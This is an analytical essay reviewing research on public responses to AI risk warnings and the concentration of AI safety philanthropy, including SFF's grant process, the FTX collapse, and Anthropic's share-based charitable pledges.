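Advocacy alone seems to do less damage. In 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues showed Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, ranging from a plain finding to a demand for a particular policy. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, written by a co-author for The Conversation, describes the experiment. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that, among the 1,235 people surveyed, Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. His credibility did not fall measurably when he discussed policy options or urged people to act.

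In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) extended the question to other topics, comparing scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Taking a position sometimes raised a scientist's credibility, and the effect depended largely on what readers thought the scientist's motive was.

These results are mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI and also want something done. However, Wilson wasn't asking for money, and nobody told the readers that his salary depended on their agreement. Climate is also a more partisan subject than AI in the United States. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 and found that Americans rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general,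 but that politics had less to do with the rating. The lower rating came mainly from a belief that AI research has unintended consequences. An AI scientist who warns about unintended consequences may therefore have less standing with an audience that already partly agrees.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. Some first read a general warning about this, and in the second study another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. As the title reports, the light-touch approach helped people resist. The same experiment would work with an essay by an AI risk organisation, telling half the readers that donors who fear AI pay the writer's salary, but nobody seems to have run it. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a climate communications specialist,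 reports searching for but not finding anyone who trains doctors, clergy and other trusted non-experts to talk about AI safety.

### Frightening messages

A warning might also fail because it is too frightening, no matter who gives it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of Berkeley proposed that dire messages about global warming threaten people's belief in a just and orderly world, and that some people protect that belief by denying the warming.

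Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either in catastrophe or with hope that technology would solve the problem. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the catastrophic ending. In the second, 45 people in 15 US cities unscrambled sentences that nudged them towards or away from that belief, then watched the same frightening advertisements. Those nudged towards it ended up more sceptical.

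This work doesn't prove that alarming messages backfire, though campaigners have cited it as proof. The first experiment compared messages, but the backlash came from people with one particular belief. The second had about 22 people in each group, and all of them saw a dire message, so it compared two kinds of listener rather than two kinds of warning.

Research on health gives nearly the opposite result. "Appealing to Fear" (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering about 27,000 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better if they also told people what they could do, and the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

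*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some researchers still hold that fear provokes defensiveness and works only in very rare cases. Effects on behaviour are also harder to establish than effects on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. That study gave people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening section, and the section made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

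The extended parallel process model is a theory meant to explain the mixture. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains it, people who feel threatened deal with the danger if they believe they can do something about it, but if they feel helpless they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or playing it down.

Health warnings differ most from AI warnings in that a frightened smoker can stop smoking, but no one can personally avoid human extinction. If the theory holds for AI, a request for money might make the warning more persuasive by giving readers something to do, even though it also gives them a reason to suspect the writer. The request would help only if readers think a gift could matter. Many people would probably feel helpless if they were told that disaster is nearly certain and then asked for $50.

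### False alarms

People may also stop heeding repeated warnings after false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with 354 students at the University of Washington, each playing the manager of a company that keeps roads clear. On each of 60 nights, they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze, so salting pays on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. A computer aid advised them, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salting.

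| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

*A compliance score of 1 means that the advice made no difference to what people did.*

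False alarms reduced trust only moderately, with an increase from 8 to 38 lowering it by less than half a point on a six-point scale. The aid that was most cautious about issuing warnings was not followed more often. It missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and people ignored it. Telling people the chance of freezing as well as what to do raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led to better decisions.

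Even the best setting was wrong on 29 of its 45 warnings, because salt costs much less than an accident. The greater the loss, the more often a sensible warning will turn out to be false. If a precaution costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents, it is worth taking at a 5% risk, and 19 out of 20 warnings at that level will come to nothing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and criticises the editors of *Nature* for dismissing talk of extinction as fearmongering. By the same reasoning, the interested speaker's 12.5% may be enough to justify an inexpensive precaution, and the original 10% may have been enough too.

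The students learned each simulated morning whether the roads had frozen. People who hear warnings of AI extinction get no such feedback, but they may still count each quiet year as a false alarm, particularly if the warning came with a date. The finding about probabilities seems most likely to carry over. A speaker who gave odds can point to them if the disaster doesn't come, but one whose appeal rests on "everyone dies" has no such defense.

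### Experiments on warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, for three preregistered studies between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

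The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first study, concern about AI's capacity to cause present harms rose. In the second, readers of the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result, but this effect did not appear in the larger third study.

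That is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, but it doesn't show whether legislators or foundations, whose time and budgets are limited, neglect one danger for the other. Oddly, people rated existential catastrophe about as significant as present harms, if each were to happen. Perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale, or perhaps many people didn't take the extinction of humanity literally.

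People can believe a warning without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. It attributes the weakness to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, their poor feel for exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare the risk with. The team comes from campaigning and communications organisations, so it has a professional interest in which messages work, but no obvious interest in this particular result. The paper's remark that there was no strong evidence of growing public fear of extinction has dated, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival.

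The closest thing to a test of whether the messenger matters comes from focus groups. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played conservative and liberal men and women a script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants hadn't heard of. In that version, the description of future dangers no longer came across as fearmongering, and many participants were horrified.

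The arithmetic predicts this, since an incident doesn't depend on anyone's word the way a forecast does. But Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. People supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so persuading them to worry may not have been necessary.

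The public may not dismiss AI executives altogether. Most American voters don't trust them to act in society's best interests (Johnson, 2026, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*), yet most Americans accept their warning that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). People can consistently hold both opinions if they think a company has more to lose than to gain by calling its own product deadly.

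An advocate speaking in person can still change some listeners' estimates of the risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book, followed by a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and then audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of these respondents didn't change their answer.

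For a single listener, a move from 50.5% to 56.9% would imply a ratio of about 1.3, the same as for the speaker who gains by warning. The match is a coincidence, but the ratio shows that the average shift was modest. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to come, and one of its two authors was the man whose persuasiveness it measured. The paper acknowledges that people may have felt pressure to give the answer the talk invited.

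The effect also depended on how much people already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and they are the people least able to check the argument or notice what it leaves out. But someone who has already heard an argument has no reason to change their mind when they hear it again, so the experts' estimates would probably change little even if Soares is right. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show whether Kestin's counterarguments had any effect.

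## What happens when a few funders supply most of the money

People who warn the public about AI usually have to convince a funder first, and there are few to choose from. If those few prefer certain kinds of work or certain ways of talking about the danger, the public may mostly hear warnings of that sort.

### How concentrated the money is

The most complete current count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026.

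| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
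| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%.

Other estimates differ because they count different things. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, while the bulletin gets $409 million by adding two public lists of grants, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The bulletin also describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks, which presumably includes some work on pandemics. If a quarter of that $1 billion went to pandemics, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money would be 47%.

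Longview's total is even less certain. In July, the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated about $354 million for 2026 by doubling six months' growth in a running total on Longview's website. The November version uses a $200 million target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some gifts also appear twice because Coefficient Giving funds other grantmakers on the list. Under any of these assumptions, Coefficient Giving still supplies roughly half the money or more.

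Counting institutions rather than donors also makes the field look more varied. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is covering $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He was also due to contribute about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

The large gap between the two oldest big funders is fairly new. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at about $46 million in 2023 and SFF's at about $30 million. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave almost twelve times as much as SFF. The counts for the two years aren't strictly comparable, but SFF's giving had hardly grown.

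### Learning what the funder likes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out in early 2025 that many organisations in the field received about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. Suppose one of them has a budget of $1 million, and publicly criticising Good Ventures would add five percentage points to its chance of losing the grant. The expected loss is $40,000. If ten funders each supplied a tenth of the budget, and the criticism added the same risk to only one grant, the expected loss would be $5,000. A group that suspects its funder dislikes criticism may stay quiet even if the funder would welcome it.

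Funders also influence grantees' plans openly. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes a grantmaker suggesting that a grantee hire for a role it hadn't considered, pushing it to be more ambitious, and pitching it a new line of work. Much of this advice is probably good, but a director can't easily ignore advice from the funder who pays most of the salaries. Berger seems aware of the problem. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he warned against believing that a funder has all the answers and can treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

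There is little direct evidence that grantees censor themselves, and most of it comes from critics. "Democratising Risk" (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised how the field studies existential risk. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over the paper, including arguments about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is good evidence that people feared losing funding, but it doesn't show that any funder would have punished them.

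In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The company that runs SFF's process, Survival and Flourishing Corp, also says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The standard on inflaming debate is vague enough that a blunt but peaceful campaigner might say less to be safe.

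When a grantee doesn't criticize its funder, it is hard to tell whether it agrees or is afraid to speak. Money also can't be the only reason so many people in the field think alike. Campos and Schiff discuss the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute the uniformity partly to the rationalists, a community that favors quantitative argument and grew up around MIRI and LessWrong before the large grants began.

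### SFF's many judges

SFF has tried to avoid relying on one person's judgement. In its 2024 round, twelve "recommenders" read the applications and estimated how much good successive dollars would do at each organisation. Tallinn and any other funders then decided how much money each recommender would control. Software cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant where that recommender thought it would do the most good, until the money ran out. An applicant could therefore get a grant with one recommender's strong support, even if most of the others were unimpressed.

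Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served as a recommender three times, first wrote about the incentives after the 2021 round. The software then assumed by default that the value of each extra dollar to an applicant fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. If a recommender rated a group's first dollar at 10 and had better uses for the money once the value dropped below 5, a group that could use $100,000 would get $50,000. If the same group persuaded the recommender that it could use $500,000, it would get $250,000. Recommenders could bend the line to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they hadn't come close to compensating fully.

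He listed what would get an applicant funded: asking for a lot of money, fitting into a familiar category, telling a clear story about their impact, knowing insiders without having an obvious conflict of interest, and avoiding associations that made people uncomfortable. He stressed that he did not want applicants to do these things. He also noticed that a large grant brings pressure to spend it, because saving the money makes it harder to raise more.

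Applicants seem to have learned what funders reward. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) reports many requests for far more than the applicant had ever spent, along with neat stories linking the project to credible people. The fund had changed its software by then, so a recommender could give a high value to the first $100,000 and almost none to the rest. Mowshowitz marked down aggressive requests, and asking for more definitely backfired with at least one recommender, but he guessed that it still helped on average. A charity's published "funding gap" may therefore partly reflect what its funders have rewarded in the past.

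He also had very little time to assess well over 100 charities. He read most applications only once, and even the strongest candidates typically got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was involved in a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admitted that this favoured insiders, but he didn't know how to fix it. A year later, he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) that there were even more good applicants and that many were outgrowing what SFF could support.

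Applicants must also get through a filter before the main round. About 40 "speculators" each have $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and only applicants that win one are guaranteed a place in the main round. In 2024 the speculators got their money back, or more, if the recommenders later thought well of their choices. This gave them a reason to fund what they expected the recommenders to like, which works against the variety that the rest of the process encourages. Applicants also don't always know who the recommenders are. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) keeps three of that year's twelve anonymous, so a group that criticises others in the field may be criticising one of its judges without knowing it.

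In 2026 the judges had less independence than some of them had thought. Survival and Flourishing Corp did not go ahead with some applications they had recommended, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash. The company also asked a panel of nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. It says the panel cannot approve or reject proposals, and that its own earlier messages wrongly suggested it could. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of that year's judges called the process slow and bad for everyone involved, but thought the grants probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

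Applicants can't plan around the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimates either. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended more than twice the upper figure. In its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which covers 2019 to 2024, no round fell below its estimate and several went well above it. A group that requested less because the estimate was low would often have asked for too little.

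### The collapse of FTX

The largest funding surprise of 2022 was a bad one for grantees. When the FTX Future Fund opened that February, its managers said they hoped to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, within the year. By September its website listed about $160 million in grants and investments across all causes.

The roughly $32 million for AI safety included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for research by Lionel Levine at Cornell. A programme for students of machine-learning safety received $490,000. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, saying it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

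Grantees that had already been paid could still have to give the money back. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company reclaim many payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and in some circumstances payments made up to two years before. The 90-day rule is why the *Overview* leaves out grants made after the beginning of August. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruist projects, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX that year. FTX's new managers also asked a court to help them trace $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received between May and September. Nobody seems to have published how much AI safety money the fund promised, how much it paid, and how much of that was then lost to creditors.

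The damage went beyond the lost grants. One person who remembered the period wrote in 2026 that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available, so many people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. A few months later, funding was back to its old level and many more people were competing for it. The writer guessed that hundreds may have made career decisions they came to regret. They had acted sensibly on what the fund told them, and probably few could have judged the finances of a cryptocurrency exchange.

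### Good Ventures withdraws

Donors can also simply change their minds. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, although it was still rich and still worried about AI. Todd's list of what it no longer supported included:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on whether digital minds could be sentient
- organisations associated with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI
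- many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence

The last case looks at least partly like the think tanks' own choice. Moskovitz explained the others in general terms in an online discussion with effective altruists. He said each cause drew on his time, attention and reputation as well as his money, and he wanted to defend fewer of them. He wouldn't go through the individual decisions because he thought every explanation gave critics something else to attack. His reluctance is understandable, but it left grantees guessing what, if anything, they had done wrong.

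Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, asked its readers for about $3 million that winter. Mowshowitz, an evaluator for another donor, wrote that he tried to ignore other funders' decisions but couldn't do so entirely when some of them were leaving whole areas. He therefore gave more weight to organisations that the rest of the field would find hard to fund.

Then, in 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, joined SFF as its second funder, and backed Lightcone Commons, even though Good Ventures had dropped its parent organisation. He may have changed his mind about these groups, or he may just prefer to fund them outside his foundation. MIRI had become much blunter in the meantime. Its leaders published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when they had no Good Ventures grant to lose, and the book evidently didn't deter Moskovitz from funding MIRI.

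### Why campaigners are short of money

Gates and other organisers of public campaigns say they are severely short of money, which can be true even though total funding has grown faster than ever.

Some of the shortage arises because the main funders prefer to make large grants. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical safety grants, who together handled more than $140 million that year. Checking a request for $50,000 can take nearly as long as checking one for $5 million, so people with that workload will tend to prefer the larger one. The Long-Term Future Fund used to specialise in small grants and made 100 to 200 of them a year. In 2025 it made 20, and its giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million. When a new funder called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, 581 applicants competed for it and 33 received funding.

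Small research projects have the same problem, but campaigns face further obstacles. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law bars it from funding election campaigns and severely restricts its support for lobbying. These legal limits can't be the whole explanation, because rich people can give their own money to political groups.

Many funders also doubt, with some reason, that public campaigns work. Few campaigns can show results beyond clicks, sign-ups and attendance, and Trippenbach and colleagues found existential risk to be the weakest theme they tested. But nobody has measured how much technical research reduces the risk of extinction either, so weak evidence of success can't by itself explain why funders prefer research.

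Some critics think that certain campaigns could do harm if they succeed. In "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that halting development would cut safety researchers off from the advanced systems they need to study. She argued that it could also move the work to less careful countries and let computing power build up, leading to a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the pause ended. Campaigners answer that companies are moving too fast for safety research to catch up. One organiser also argued for funding groups with many different ideologies, so that AI doesn't become a left-right issue as climate change did, but admitted that some of these groups are controversial among the others. Informed donors disagree about these questions, and at least one ranked PauseAI US highly in 2024.

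Caution about reputation has the most evidence because funders have openly described it. Moskovitz gave it as a reason for the 2024 withdrawal, and SFF's rule against inflaming debate is another example. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed friction within their institution over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work. Longview has run a public fund that chose projects whose benefits it could easily explain to many kinds of donors, which would tend to exclude politically awkward projects.

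Campaigners often suspect that funders with ties to AI companies don't want to pay for attacks on those companies. The evidence for this is limited so far. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his published priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and SFF matched donations to MIRI, which wants an international halt. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, but the grantees it names are a law institute's European team, a safety hub in Singapore and a governance institute, not protest groups. A preference for respectable organisations would explain both Astralis's choices and much of the campaigners' trouble raising money. Company ties may matter more for other donors. One critic has predicted that money from Anthropic's staff will go overwhelmingly to technical research and squeeze out people who want to shut the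 industry down.

### What the funders say

The large funders reply that they paid for things nobody else would have. Coefficient Giving's favourite example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2019 it was a side project run by students with links to Stanford, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Funders tend to remember their successes best, and people who want to stop AI companies may object that many of the alumni work for those companies. But an early grant of that size to a student project does not look cautious.

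Funders also sometimes support groups they disagree with, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016. Berger writes that his organisation has traditionally funded whatever is cost-effective enough, regardless of the strategy behind it, which helps it stay open to what grantees know. This protects unusual ideas, although the funder still decides what counts as cost-effective.

Its staff have given somewhat different accounts of why good work went unfunded. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that it had too few grantmakers, but also that staff found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start when they looked for opportunities they had missed. After an open call for proposals in early 2025, its technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year. His colleague Julian Hazell thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same as the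 team grew. The call may have prompted new projects, or it may have brought in existing ones that nobody had had time to find.

The biggest funders also say they want other donors to contribute. In its newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) highlighted an article by Berger and his director of partnerships on why AI safety needs more philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar on AI safety, because outsiders can pay for work that Good Ventures can't or won't. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) similarly recommends grants beyond what Tallinn was willing to pay for.

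In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. This makes grantees less likely to close because one donor goes bankrupt or changes its mind. It helps campaigners less if Coefficient Giving's staff dislike their work, because new donors who follow the staff's advice will probably turn them down too.

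## Safety donations that come from AI company shares

Many of the new donors whom Coefficient Giving hopes to advise became rich by working for AI companies or investing in them. When those companies do well, these donors can give more to groups that warn about the companies' products. The financial connection between AI companies and safety funders began long before Anthropic's listing, with money going from a safety funder to an AI company.

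### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership in which its executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this deal in response.

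Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy got no shares for its $30 million, so the conflict of interest was personal at first and became financial later. Both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI, then left and founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, has said he has a financial interest in both companies through her.

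Effective altruists later argued about the grant online. One wrote that they would have been highly suspicious of it if they hadn't trusted Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy. Another answered that nobody's judgement can withstand conflicts this severe. That probably goes too far, since people sometimes judge their friends fairly. But trust in Karnofsky doesn't remove the conflict, and Open Philanthropy's account gave no sign that he or the two advisers had stayed out of the decision.

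The critics knew about the household because Open Philanthropy had disclosed it. One critic noted that Open Philanthropy had since changed its policy on publishing relationships and might not mention similar ties today. Funders have an awkward incentive to keep quiet about their friendships, because disclosing them will draw more complaints.

Karnofsky has defended the board seat as a way to help govern OpenAI at a crucial early stage, while acknowledging that some people think the company has made the world worse. He left the board in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, where his wife is president, had hired him to work on safety. He no longer runs a funder, so his job gives Coefficient Giving no direct stake in Anthropic. But his former colleagues there still have a connection to Anthropic through him when they consider grants to its critics.

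### The early investors

Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors. Someone who fears AI can reasonably buy shares in an AI company, because the money may help a careful developer keep up with careless ones, and any profit can pay for safety work. But owning the shares also gives them a reason to keep believing that the company is careful.

Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source, valued the stake at $500 million. If that figure was right, the shares are probably worth several times as much now.

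After the transfer, the couple's own income no longer depends on the shares. Their philanthropy could still depend on Anthropic, because a nonprofit that keeps the shares will have more to give away if the company prospers. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares. There is even less public information about what Tallinn has done with his stake.

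FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic while its founder was funding AI safety work. Fortune reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, after FTX went bankrupt, and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. The safety groups that had counted on FTX received none of the money.

### What Anthropic's owners have promised

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*. The founders, the company and its employees have all promised shares to charity:

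| Who is giving | Value at $83 a share | How firm the promise is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion | They can revoke it | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic, through its Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The fund already has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable |
| Employees, with Anthropic's match | About $66 billion, an estimate | The company has filed the terms of the match | Mostly spring 2027 |

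The largest and least certain promise comes from Anthropic's co-founders. Before the sale, Anthropic had to file a description of its business and finances with the US securities regulator. In the filing, each co-founder promises to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Canelakes notes that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when to give, how much to give at a time, or who will receive the donations.

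In October, the pledged shares were worth about $79 billion at the last price private investors had paid. Less than a month later they were worth $112 billion, although the founders had not increased their pledges.

If the founders keep the pledge, their remaining 20% will still be worth about $28 billion at the offer price, or $4 billion each. They will also keep control of 50.1% of shareholder votes on general matters through a special share held by a company they own, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Sataua reports that a founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

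The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a charity, so that it can give in different ways. It suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. The fund's shares may not be used for lobbying or politics. The paper's examples don't include outside AI safety groups, and Anthropic lists safety research as something it does in-house. The $70 billion may therefore do very little for AI risk organisations.

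Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the board could make the first addition at $124.50 a share. The fund could then hold 7% of the company instead of 5%, and each share would be worth 50% more, so the fund's value would rise from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

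Anthropic matches share pledges three-to-one for longer-serving employees and one-to-one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged $23 billion and the match would add $53 billion. Early employees have most of the influence over these donations because they tend to own more shares and the company adds more for each share they pledge.

The money may be slow to reach charities even after the waiting period, which lasts up to 180 days for most employees. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later. US law sets no deadline for these funds to pay the money out.

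The first gifts have gone to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area. The first recipients include a food bank, a shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury Secretary said that one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. These gifts are a poor guide to what employees will do once they can use their shares.

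### Projections of $40 billion a year

The most widely repeated forecast of AI philanthropy comes from Nan Ransohoff of Stripe. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains that Ransohoff added up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got roughly $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, which nobody has promised to do, that would be $37 billion. Berger rounded it to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith.

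The result depends heavily on the 10% payout rate. American private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5% a year, which would give $18.5 billion. If share prices also halved, the total would be about $9 billion. Ransohoff thought it could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, which implies a payout rate of about 13.5%.

The OpenAI Foundation is giving much more slowly than that. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that much of its roughly $130 billion exists only on paper, as a 26% stake in OpenAI. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which would be less than 1% of the total.

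Only part of this money would go to AI safety, but the field is still small. If AI safety received 5% of the $37 billion, that would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as the field's main funders together expected to give in 2026.

### If the shares fall

Suppose a charitable fund has $10 billion, with 60% of it in one AI company, and gives away 10% a year. If the company's shares fall by 80% and nothing else changes, the fund loses

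*60% × 80% = 48%*

It now has $5.2 billion, and its yearly grants drop from $1 billion to $520 million. If the shares double instead, it has $16 billion and can give $1.6 billion a year.

| Share of the fund in the AI company | Yearly grants after an 80% fall | Yearly grants if the shares double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $960 million | $1.05 billion |
| 30% | $760 million | $1.3 billion |
| 60% | $520 million | $1.6 billion |
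| 90% | $280 million | $1.9 billion |

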